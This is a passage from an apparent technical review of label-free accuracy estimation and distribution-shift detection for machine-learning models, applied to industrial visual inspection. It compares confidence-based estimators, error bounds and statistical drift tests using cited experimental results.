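Disagreement might equal the error rate if many such networks, as a group, are calibrated on the new images. For example, of the parts that 80% of the networks call defective, 80% would really be defective. A random network would then misclassify about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of those parts, and two random networks would also disagree on about 32% of them. But if a dim lamp hides a scratch and every network passes the part, the networks agree and the error goes uncounted.

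The estimates of 87% and 78% differ because difference of confidences uses the fall in mean confidence, while average thresholded confidence counts the images that fall below a threshold. Suppose 150 of 1,000 images drop from 98% confidence to 58%, below the threshold, and the rest stay the same. The mean falls by 150 × 40 / 1,000 = 6 points, so difference of confidences adds 60 errors, while average thresholded confidence adds 150. The higher error count can still be closer to the truth, because an overconfident classifier may also make new errors on images whose confidence has not fallen. If 600 images instead drop from 98% to 88% and stay above the threshold, the mean again falls by 6 points, but average thresholded confidence still gives 93%.

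Temperature scaling changes the first two estimates but not the disagreement between models, because it doesn't change the predicted classes. Garg and colleagues point out that it also doesn't affect average thresholded confidence when there are only two classes, so a plant whose classifier only separates good parts from defective ones can't improve that estimate by recalibrating this way.

### The original experiments

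Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, introduced difference of confidences. They used 12 networks trained on ImageNet and tested the estimates on new collections of images that included video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The table gives the average error in estimating accuracy:

| Estimate | Average error (percentage points) |
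|---|---|
| Accuracy has not changed | 23 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 7.2 |
| Difference of confidences with a fitted correction | 5.0 |

For the fitted correction, they used labelled images with artificial damage to learn how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. They also tried common measures of the distance between two sets of images. Some of these measures predicted accuracy well on artificially damaged images, but none beat average confidence on the new collections.

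Difference of confidences was less accurate than plain average confidence on two of the eight kinds of artificial damage, both of them types of blur. This matters for inspection because a lens can drift out of focus. Even the corrected estimate was off by 38.9 points on photographs that other researchers had chosen because they fool classifiers.

Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence a year later and compared it with the other three methods. These are some of their average errors, in percentage points, after temperature scaling:

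| Shifted images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs and drawings | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial damage | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, familiar sub-types | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new sub-types | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
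| Objects, new sub-types | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Average thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but its errors were large in the last two. In those rows, the classes stayed the same but included sub-types of animal or object that were absent from training. A new product variant or a new form of a known defect would be similar. A correction learned from other shifts helps only partly. Fitting one on familiar sub-types reduced the error of difference of confidences on new sub-types from 24.4 to 13.3 points, which was still worse than the 10.2 points of average thresholded confidence without any correction.

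They also proved that average thresholded confidence works in a simple model where the classifier relies on one useful feature and one misleading feature, and only the link between the misleading feature and the label changes. If the useful feature's range also narrows, the method overestimates accuracy. A dimming lamp that lowers the contrast of every defect might have this effect.

### Later comparisons

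No method has been the best on every kind of image since then. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, report these average errors in percentage points:

| Shifted images | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, artificial damage | 17.4 | 15.0 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
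| ImageNet, artificial damage | 17.3 | 13.7 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 21.7 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 12.0 |
| Wildlife photographs from other sites | 23.9 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

An engineer who chose a method from the wildlife results would have picked one that was 17 points off on the tissue slides.

Kim and colleagues also studied a more elaborate use of disagreement. When many networks' accuracy on new images is plotted against their accuracy on old ones, the results often lie close to a straight line (after a rescaling). The rate at which pairs of networks agree often follows the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can use it to find the line, then use the line to estimate accuracy on the new images from accuracy on the old ones. The method fails for some shifts. When random noise was added to small photographs, networks that were 92% to 95%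 accurate on clean images scored anywhere from about 10% to 50%, and the estimates were off by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The average error on tissue slides was 12.9 points.

The same researchers improved these estimates with test-time adaptation, which adjusts some of a network's internal values using the unlabelled new images. The estimates' average error fell from 10.8 to 2.3 points on the noisy photographs and from 12.9 to 1.4 on the tissue slides. On the slides, adaptation also more than halved the networks' error rate. But a plant would need many networks and would have to let its inspection model change during production, so any earlier validation might no longer apply.

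#### Overestimates and a cautious bound

These methods mostly err in the dangerous direction, by overestimating accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg tested them on 11 sets of images, including satellite images and tissue slides. Average confidence overestimated accuracy in 88% of cases, difference of confidences in 83% and average thresholded confidence in 70%. The overestimates grew as accuracy fell.

Their alternative is an upper limit on the error rate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on old images and disagree with it on new ones. If a simple critic can do both, the model may be badly wrong about the new images. The limit is

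new error rate ≤ old error rate + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on old images) + sampling allowance.

Suppose the model had a 4% error rate at validation, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old images and 20% of the new ones. Adding the 18-point rise in disagreement to the validation error gives 22%. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new images and 99% confidence, the sampling allowance adds 10.7 points, so the limit is about 33%.

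The limit held in 99% of tests on ordinary models, but was 15 points away from the true error rate on average. It held in only 75% of tests on models trained to represent old and new images alike, because that training makes it harder for a critic to treat the two sets differently. *ODD* (2025) refines the limit by measuring how much the old and new images overlap. This brings it closer to the true error rate, though it holds somewhat less often.

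The limit also depends on the assumption that the critic finds at least as much extra disagreement as the true labels would show. A critic could classify every bottle with a bright band as defective, which would put the limit near 100%. That is about right if the band is a flaw but far too high if it is glare.

#### Severe failures in radar

The worst recent results for the standard methods come from radar. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 71 recordings made at sea over three days. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one recording, and tested each detector on the other 70. Their error measure gives severe and mild failures equal weight. When detectors had to decide only whether a target was present, average confidence was off by 32 points, difference of confidences by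 31 and average thresholded confidence by 27. The estimates were least accurate when the detector performed worst, because it stayed confident while making mistakes.

Their own method was off by only two points. It compares the detector's output probabilities with the class proportions in the training data. If half the training examples were targets and the detector now finds targets in only 10% of new examples, at least 40% of its predictions must be wrong, provided that half the new examples are still targets. That condition is a problem for inspection, where the share of defective parts can change. If a bad batch raised that share from 1% to 5% and the model detected every defective part, the method would report about four points of error that did not exist.

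### Image changes with and without a loss of accuracy

An inaccurate estimate of accuracy can still rise and fall with the true accuracy, which may be enough for a warning. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, studied a model that classifies tissue images as tumour or normal. Three hospitals that used the same type of scanner served as the reference, and they tested the model on two others with different scanners. They drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two hospitals, with half of the images showing tumours.

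They measured the change in the images in four ways and compared it with the ordinary variation between reference batches. All four measures showed a large shift at both hospitals, but the model got worse at only one of them:

| | First new hospital | Second new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Image shift (Mahalanobis distance) | About 130 times ordinary variation | About 270 times ordinary variation |
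| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

By this measure, the shift was twice as large at the hospital where the model did slightly better. An alarm based on the images alone would have gone off at both hospitals. The confidence index fell only where performance fell, so it would have distinguished the two.

The index is twice the average distance of the predicted tumour probability from 0.5. With two classes this equals 2 × mean confidence − 1, so when the index fell by 0.05 to 0.06, mean confidence fell by only about three points. Difference of confidences would have estimated a three-point loss of accuracy. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, but a fall of 0.25 in AUROC with balanced classes normally means a much larger loss of accuracy than three points. The index was a useful warning in this case but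 would have been a poor estimate of the accuracy loss.

The 40 batches are also weaker evidence than they appear, because each hospital's batches all came from the same pool of images. The experiment therefore contains only one harmful shift and one harmless one. The same kind of index might have given little warning in the radar tests, where the detectors' confidence stayed high while they failed.

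### Population changes mixed with data faults

A change in the population can also coincide with a fault in how a system records it. Leest and colleagues (October 2026) test the two separately and together, using the music-service simulations from the second section. Importance weighting handled a real fall in customer activity but not a recording fault. Optimal transport, which matches each new record to an old labelled one and reuses its label, handled the recording fault, with an average error in F1 of 0.05, but not the fall in activity, where the error was 0.41. When both happened together, both methods did worse than assuming no change, which gave an error of 0.06, compared with 0.11 for importance weighting and 0.36 for optimal transport.

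They recreate both changes on old labelled data by applying the known fault to the old records and weighting them to match the current population, then measure the model's performance on the result. In one set of tests on the music service, with simulated faults that left values missing, the average error in F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.112 for assuming no change. The combination was usually the best in their other tests too, but assuming no change was slightly better for F1 on loan defaults with missing values.

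These experiments all used tabular data, but the idea suits a factory. If a light meter shows that a lamp has lost 20% of its output, an engineer could darken the labelled validation images by the same amount, weight them to match today's mix of products, and run the model on them. The accuracy estimate would be only as good as the simulation, since darkening a stored image does not reproduce the extra noise or altered shadows caused by a dim lamp.

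The method also requires knowing which faults have occurred. The researchers mostly assumed this knowledge, and the errors grew when they left some faults unidentified. In a 12-week example, the method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of customers who cancelled nearly doubled. The drop was unrelated to the simulated faults, and its cause remained unknown.

### Turning estimated errors into an alarm

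A plant that checks an estimate every hour will eventually get a high one by chance. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* deals with this by adapting Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, described in the second section, to work without new labels. For a classifier, the adapted version works like this:

1. Train a second model, the error estimator, on labelled data to predict where the classifier goes wrong.
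2. On other labelled data, choose a threshold for the estimator's score. Above it, most parts should be real errors, with at most 20% false flags in the paper's experiments. Among the thresholds that meet this limit, choose the one that catches the most errors.
3. In production, track the share of parts above the threshold. Subtract the share of false flags measured in step 2 and a margin for chance. The result is a lower limit on the share of parts that are both flagged and wrong.
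4. Raise an alarm when this lower limit exceeds an upper limit on the same share at calibration, plus a tolerance.

Suppose that at calibration the estimator correctly flagged 5% of parts as errors and wrongly flagged another 1%, for a total of 6%. It now flags 10%. With a margin of 1.5 points, the lower limit on the current error rate is 10 − 1 − 1.5 = 7.5%. If the upper limit on the error rate at calibration is 5.5% and the tolerance is one point, the alarm level is 6.5%. The lower limit is above this level, so the monitor raises an alarm.

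The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the share of correctly classified parts that the estimator flags does not rise above its level at calibration. A harmless change can raise that share. For example, new packaging film might make every part look difficult even though the classifier still gets them right. False flags would then multiply, and the monitor might raise an alarm. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed alarms. If the classifier starts to pass a new defect and the estimator does not flag it, the tracked share stays the same.

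The tests of the monitor used four tabular datasets and gradually added kinds of record that had mostly been removed from the training data. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that tracked the average estimated error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The full monitor worked even though the error estimators were poor, explaining at most about a quarter of the variation in the true errors.

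On US census data, where the shifts were real differences between states and years, the monitor detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but just 2% of its alarms were false. Some of the missed shifts may have been tiny, because any increase in error counted as harmful. Alarms came on average about 430 records after the shift.

Another illustrative test used photographs of celebrities and a network that did badly on blond men. When the researchers began showing the network many more blond men, the monitor's signal stayed close to one calculated from the true errors. But the labelled data already included blond men, so the error estimator could learn from it that they were difficult, while a plant has no labelled examples of a defect that has never occurred.

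### One defect in 1,000 parts

Most of these experiments measured overall accuracy, which hardly depends on missed defects when defects are rare. Suppose a line makes 100,000 parts, of which 100 are defective, and the miss rate rises from 5% to 20%. The model then misses 20 defects instead of five, which is serious for the customer, but overall accuracy falls by only 15/100,000, or 0.015 percentage points. The smallest average error in the tables above, 0.8 points, is more than 50 times as large. If the false reject rate fell from 4% to 3.98% at the same time, overall accuracy would rise.

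Collecting more images is hardly practical. An unbiased estimator that counts about 4% of parts as errors would need nearly seven million parts to reduce its standard error to 0.0075 percentage points. At 1,250 parts an hour, that would take more than seven months of continuous production.

An engineer could estimate missed defects by adding up the probability of a defect that the model assigns to each part it passes. If the model passes about 96,000 parts, as in this example, with a mean confidence of 99.9%, the expected number of missed defects is 96. At 99.99% it is about ten. To match the real increase from five to 20, mean confidence would have to fall from 99.995% to 99.979%, a drop of 0.016 percentage points. The best-calibrated models in the third section had errors of around one percentage point, which is much larger than that drop.

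Large failures are easier to detect. If a lamp fault makes the model reject 15% of parts instead of 4%, some of these estimators would probably show it, but so would the reject rate, which every plant can count. When one part in 1,000 is defective, almost every rejected part is good unless a bad batch has arrived, so the reject rate closely approximates the false reject rate. The estimators are more useful where the classes are closer in size, for example in a classifier that sorts rejected parts by type of defect.

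An anomaly detector has no confidence scores to average. Averaging the distance between each part's score and the operating threshold instead can give false reassurance. In the first section's example of 110 parts, the average distance was 11. When all the scores fell by 10, it rose to 19, which could be misread as greater confidence. The total number of errors fell from five to four because the false rejects disappeared, but the miss rate rose from 10% to 40%.

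## Experiments with statistical tests for changes in the images

Most of the estimators in the last section need a classifier's confidence scores. A monitor can instead test whether the incoming images differ from earlier ones. This also works for an anomaly detector. In experiments, the better tests detect a large change that affects every image within a few dozen images. Slight changes, and changes that affect only some of the images, can take thousands of images to detect. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Most of the evidence comes from photographs, aerial images, simulations and tabular data.

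### From images to an alarm

A typical monitor works like this:

1. An engineer chooses a reference set, such as 1,000 images from a week when inspectors checked the line and found it running well.
2. Software reduces each image to one or more numbers. These could be its average brightness, its embedding or the class probabilities that the model outputs.
3. The software does the same for a window of recent images, such as the last 100.
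4. A statistical test compares the two sets of numbers and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would plausibly produce.

The software reduces the images because comparing them pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge whether they look alike. If a part sits three pixels further left than usual, many pixels change although the part is the same. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) add in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* that a monitor that uses the model's own outputs should not use the model's training images as its reference images. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so its outputs on new images would look different even if nothing had changed.

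### Four ways to compare old and new images

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares reference and new images on one number at a time, such as average brightness. For every possible value, it calculates the share of images in each set that fall below that value. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 40 of 100 reference images have a brightness below 118, compared with 65 of 100 new ones, and the gap is smaller at every other value. The statistic is then 0.25. With samples of this size, a gap above about 0.19 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

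The population stability index, or PSI, divides the values into bins and compares the share of images in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

If 20% of the reference images are dark, 60% medium and 20% bright, and the shares in the new images are 40%, 50% and 10%, the PSI is 0.139 + 0.018 + 0.069 = 0.23. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the PSI is above 0.2, whatever the number of images.

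Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole embeddings. It needs a measure of similarity between two images, usually k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared discrepancy is

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new),

where each average covers all pairs of different images. If two old images have an average similarity of 0.60, two new ones also 0.60, and an old and a new one 0.45, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.30. Without a change, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero.

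To check whether 0.30 could be due to chance, the software shuffles the old and new images together, splits them at random and recalculates the figure, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 0.30 or more, the test reports a change. This can be slow, because 5,000 old and 5,000 new images form 25 million old-new pairs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) compares the images in batches instead. With 50 batches, each containing 100 old and 100 new images, there are only 500,000 old-new pairs and no shuffling is needed. In the paper's simulations, this method detected more changes than the full test for the same amount of computing.

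A fourth method trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones, using half of each set, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be about 50%. An accuracy of 58% on 200 test images would be fairly strong evidence of a change, but on 50 images it could easily be luck. Engineers can also look at the images the classifier most confidently labels as new to see what changed.

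This method can find differences that don't matter. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) warns that the classifier's input must not include anything that increases with time, because the classifier could then use it to separate any two periods. In a factory, that would include a date code or serial number printed on the part.

### *Failing Loudly* and its reproduction

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the comparison that later work usually starts from. They used handwritten digits and small photographs, and applied ten kinds of change, including noise, rotation and the removal of images of one class. Each change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The table shows how often four of the methods detected the changes, averaged over all of them:

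| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output probabilities, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Features from an untrained network, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's output probabilities, which the station already calculates, worked best overall. The method tests each class probability separately and divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests to limit false alarms. With 100 images, it detected 64% of changes that affected every image, but only 25% of changes that affected a tenth of the images. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 66% of changes that affected a tenth of them.

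*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment at the online retailer Trendyol. It reproduced three methods: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on raw pixels, the same test on random combinations of pixels, and MMD. On average, each method's detection rates differed from the originals by three to five percentage points, so the original results for these methods seem reliable. The paper did not repeat the test on output probabilities, which was the most successful in the original experiment.

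Their results also show how much depends on the share of images that change. The next table gives the smallest sample at which the pixel test typically reported a change. (In the last row, the columns give the share of one class's images that the researchers removed.)

| Change | 100% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Rotation, displacement and zoom | 200 | 500 | Not detected with 10,000 |
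| Removal of one class | 10,000 | 10,000 | Not detected with 10,000 |

A line that makes 1,250 parts an hour produces 50 images in less than three minutes and 10,000 in eight hours. A lamp fault changes every image, so it belongs in the first column. A new defect on one part in 1,000 is a hundred times rarer than the changes in the last column.

Testing each number separately also misses changes in how the numbers relate to each other, for example if bright images used to be sharp and are now blurred, while the overall shares of bright and blurred images stay the same. In Pullu and colleagues' tests on synthetic tabular data, separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests missed every change in two of five groups of data streams. MMD detected them all, though the tests included the correct labels, which a plant wouldn't have.

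### Window size in the remote-sensing study

Almansour and Tonguz tested two open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. They also tested the single-image scores covered in the fourth section.

They trained three networks on one collection of aerial images and used each network's embeddings to compare it with two others. All three networks became less accurate on the new collections:

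| Network | Accuracy on original images / AID collection | Accuracy on original images / UCMerced collection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% / 88.2% | 98.2% / 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% / 91.0% | 98.4% / 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% / 93.3% | 98.8% / 91.5% |

(The accuracy on the original images differs slightly between columns because each comparison uses only the classes that both collections share.)

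They took four tests from Alibi-Detect: Kolmogorov-Smirnov, MMD, least-squares density difference (a relative of MMD) and Cramér-von Mises. The Cramér-von Mises test sums the squared gaps between the two cumulative distributions, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest gap. They also took the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test from NannyML, along with three measures of distance between distributions: Hellinger, Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein.

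With ResNet-18 embeddings and the UCMerced images, detection generally improved as the window grew. The Cramér-von Mises test detected the change in most windows even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger detector had a low detection rate with small windows, probably because it compares shares of images in bins, and 16 images leave most bins nearly empty. It improved with larger windows. Scores for single images did poorly on the same collections, so pooling even 16 images can help a great deal.

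Even with larger windows, the choice of detector remained unclear because the same detector behaved differently with other networks and with the other collection. A test and window size chosen from the ResNet-18 results might therefore work less well with a different network. Almansour and Tonguz recommend testing the methods under the conditions expected in use. At a plant, that could mean photographing parts with a dimmed lamp or a slightly unfocused lens and checking which tests detect the change.

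Larger windows also take longer to fill. At 1,250 parts an hour, 16 images arrive in 46 seconds and 64 in about three minutes, which would suit most factories. The study's timings cover only the calculation, not this wait. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, and Alibi-Detect's MMD and density-difference tests, which used a graphics processor, were faster still.

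These windows were an easy case, because every image in them came from the new collection. The collections also differed in several ways, including location and camera, so the results don't show which differences the tests responded to. The detection rate was calculated only on windows that had changed, so a detector that raised an alarm every time would score 100%.

### Locating the images that changed

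After an alarm, an engineer wants to know which images changed. *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict whether an image came from before or after the change. If the model can confidently rule out one of the two periods, the method marks the image as changed. Conformal prediction, described in the fourth section, determines what counts as confident, using images held out from training. The method repeats this with many random selections of training images and takes the median result.

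The researchers tested a subtle change using photographs of ten classes of object, including the tench, a fish. The tench faced one way in the first period and the other way in the second, while the other nine classes stayed the same. Each period had 250 images, and 98 of the 500 showed tench. The researchers chose these numbers because no method did better than guessing with fewer images. For easier changes, in which one class replaced another, they used 60 images per period and ten changed images in total.

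Their method with decision trees did best on the fish, reaching an AUROC of about 0.90 for ranking changed images above unchanged ones when they repeated the training 5,000 times. The embeddings clearly contained the difference, since a linear boundary could separate fish facing left, fish facing right and everything else, but the methods still needed many examples to find that boundary without labels. A fifth of the images had changed in this test, a far larger share than a new defect would normally affect.

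### False alarms from repeated testing

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If a plant runs one independent test a day for 30 days, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. Hourly tests, or separate tests on brightness, sharpness and each number in an embedding, would make false alarms routine.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 30 tests, each uses a level of 5%/30 = 0.17%, and the probability of any false alarm stays below 5%. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With 100 old and 100 new images, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap needed for an alarm rises from 0.19 to 0.27. If the monitor tests 32 numbers each day for 30 days, the gap needed rises to 0.32, and the plant would then need nearly three times as many images in each set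 to get an alarm at 0.19.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated a month of daily monitoring with tabular census data rather than images. Each day's records came from the same source as the reference set, so every alarm was false. PSI, with the usual threshold of 0.2, depended heavily on the number of records:

| Records per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
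| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

PSI behaves this way because small samples fill the bins unevenly. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/50 = 0.18 for one feature, so a monitor tracking 14 features will almost always find at least one above 0.2. With 200 records, the average is about 0.045. PSI would have the same small-sample problem with image statistics, so a fixed threshold is a bad choice for small windows.

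Singh then gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, with 200 records a day. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days after the change began, with the first alarm after two days on average. The classifier that separates old data from new raised an alarm on 46% of those days, with the first after 6.4 days on average. MMD never detected the change, probably because its default settings compared all 14 features together and only one had changed. MMD did succeed on related features in Pullu and colleagues' data, so neither comparing features together nor testing them one at a time is safe alone.

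Singh's results are less useful for judging corrections. Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The uncorrected tests also gave false alarms on an average of at most 0.6 days in 30, which is suspiciously few because even a single daily test at the 5% level should give 1.5.

#### Overlapping windows

Many monitors test again after every image, so a window of 100 images shares 99 with the previous one. If one test gives no alarm, the next probably won't either. Cobb and Van Looveren simulated a Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor with a significance level of 1 in 1,000, at which independent tests would give a false alarm about once every 1,000 tests. The average wait for a false alarm was 11 times as long with windows of 100 images and 72 times as long with windows of 500.

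This monitor raises fewer false alarms but is much less sensitive than its owner intended. A plant that accepts one false alarm in 1,000 tests could lower the threshold and detect real changes sooner.

One solution is to simulate the whole monitoring process and choose the threshold that gives the desired average time between false alarms. Bhuniya, De and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Monitoring of Image Streams Using Energy Statistics*, do this by removing the noise from reference images, adding new random noise and running the monitor on the result. They aimed for an average of 100 tests between false alarms and came close in most simulations. On images of woven fabric, the average was 83.

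A target average of 100 parts between false alarms would be far too low for a monitor that tests after every part. At 1,250 parts an hour, it would give a false alarm about every five minutes. Reducing this to one false alarm per month of continuous production would require a target of 900,000 parts. The simulated images contain only the variation in the reference images and random pixel noise, so the monitor would probably give more false alarms on the real line than calculated.

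### Sequential tests and their delay

A sequential test allows engineers to check the result after every image without raising the overall probability of a false alarm. One type works like a series of bets. Suppose half of the reference images have a brightness below 118. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets a fifth of its current money that the next image will be below 118. Its money grows by 20% after a win and shrinks by 20% after a loss. When nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20 units, the total probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long it runs.

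If a lamp fails and 90% of images fall below 118, the money reaches 20 units after about 21 images. If only 60% do, it takes about 150 images. Long stable periods delay later detection because a run of fair bets slowly uses up the money. After 1,000 ordinary images, the monitor would need about 165 images instead of 21 to detect the same lamp failure. As a remedy, Oda describes starting new series of bets at intervals and dividing the permitted false-alarm probability among them.

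In Oda's experiments, mostly on synthetic data, a betting test gave no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect changes than ordinary tests repeated without correction. In another comparison, on clear changes, the betting test took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long. For borderline changes, the repeated tests reached a firm conclusion in 63% of runs, but these conclusions were split almost evenly between the two possible ones. The delay therefore seems worthwhile, especially since finding a lamp fault in two minutes instead of one makes little difference to most plants.

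*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) reports a test that detects changes in images much faster than an existing sequential test. Both were tried on small photographs with 15 types of artificial damage, each at its highest severity. With 50 reference images, the new test detected 80% of the changes within 20 images, while the existing test needed 94. With 30 reference images, the new test needed 23 and the existing test 3,757. Milder changes, such as those from a slowly ageing lamp, would take longer to detect.

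### What each representation can detect

No test can detect a change that disappears when the software reduces an image to numbers. Suppose an image has a million pixels with an average brightness of 120. A lamp that loses 5% of its output lowers the average by six grey levels, which is easy to detect. A scratch of 200 pixels, each 50 levels darker than before, lowers the average by only 0.01. If one part in 1,000 has the scratch, the average over a window of 1,000 images falls by 0.00001. More images won't help much, because ordinary variation in lighting will be far larger than that.

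Bhuniya and colleagues use the opposite kind of representation, a map of each image's edges, so that slight changes in brightness or contrast do not set off an alarm. This suits a plant that needs to find cracks, but the software could miss a failing lamp until the light is so weak that edges start to disappear. By then, the inspection model may already be missing faint scratches.

They compared edge maps with two kinds of block average on simulated shapes with heavy noise. All three versions used the same statistical test. The table gives the average number of images between the start of the change and the alarm:

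| Simulated change | Edge map | Averages of 4 × 4 pixels | Averages of 16 pixels in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin line grows longer | 3.3 | 5.0 | 14.7 |
| Faint line grows darker | 7.4 | 10.5 | 18.6 |
| Circle shrinks | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Notch opens in a rounded shape | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Edges worked better for thin lines, which averaging blurs, and averages worked better when large areas changed. With less noise, the delay in detecting the faint line depended mainly on when it became dark enough for the software to recognise it as an edge, because the monitor had almost nothing to detect before then.

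They also tested the edge map on a photograph of real woven fabric with artificial defects, and it raised an alarm after about two images on average. But once the defect appeared, it was in the same place in every later image. This is a good model of a damaged roller that marks every metre of cloth, but not of a rare defect that appears in varying places.

Even when a test tracks a single number, it can miss a change if it checks for the wrong kind. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* simulated numbers whose typical value stayed the same while their spread or the shape of their distribution changed. A version of the test that checked only whether values had become higher or lower detected almost none of these changes in 1,000 observations, while a version that checked the spread detected nearly all of them. A flickering lamp could cause a similar change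 by making some images brighter and others darker without changing the average brightness.

The inspection model's own embeddings and outputs did well in *Failing Loudly*, but they have a blind spot too. Cobb and Van Looveren point out that a model may discard any information that didn't help it separate its original classes. Engineers often train networks to ignore changes in brightness, for example, and the embeddings of such a network may barely change as a lamp fades. An embedding of the whole image may also hardly change when a defect covers only a few pixels. (A later section describes how an embedding filter performed on two production lines.)

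A plant could track several representations at once, such as average brightness, sharpness, embeddings of small regions and the model's outputs. This covers more kinds of change, but each added representation means more tests, which require stricter thresholds or more images. A light meter or a daily photograph of a grey card is a simpler way to check a lamp than any of these tests.

### Reference sets that omit normal variation

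A monitor will treat any normal condition missing from its reference set as a change. If engineers collect all the reference images during one week in June, the monitor may raise alarms when a new batch of steel arrives with a duller surface or when low winter sun reaches the camera.

Adding those conditions to the reference set only partly solves the problem. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a camera that photographs animals day and night. Every night, the recent window contains only night images, so it differs from the reference set, which includes both. If half the reference images are dark and all the new ones are, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is about 0.5, far above any reasonable threshold.

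The monitor has to compare new images with reference images taken under similar conditions. An engineer can keep a separate reference set for each product, material batch or shift, though each set will be smaller. Cobb and Van Looveren also describe a test that reports only differences that such context cannot explain. Someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable. If the engineer sets the monitor to accept darker images on the night shift, it may fail to detect a lamp failure at night.

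The choice of reference images can also cause alarms. Pullu and colleagues used retail data, taking the reference records from the start of one table and the current records from successive parts of another. Two columns of identification numbers differed between the samples even without drift, with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of about 0.20. The change they deliberately introduced produced a gap of only 0.06. The test raised an alarm at every point, even when nothing had really changed. A factory could make a similar mistake by taking its reference images from the first minutes of each shift, before the lamps have warmed up, and comparing them with images from the whole day.

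Past variation can help set the threshold. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) proposes comparing each new difference with the differences that normally occur between windows of industrial data. Pullu and colleagues used a similar method for a faster version of MMD, setting the threshold from 29 windows with no introduced change. The test detected 80% of the windows with strong changes and gave false alarms in 3% of the others. It detected none of the weak changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels in their data.

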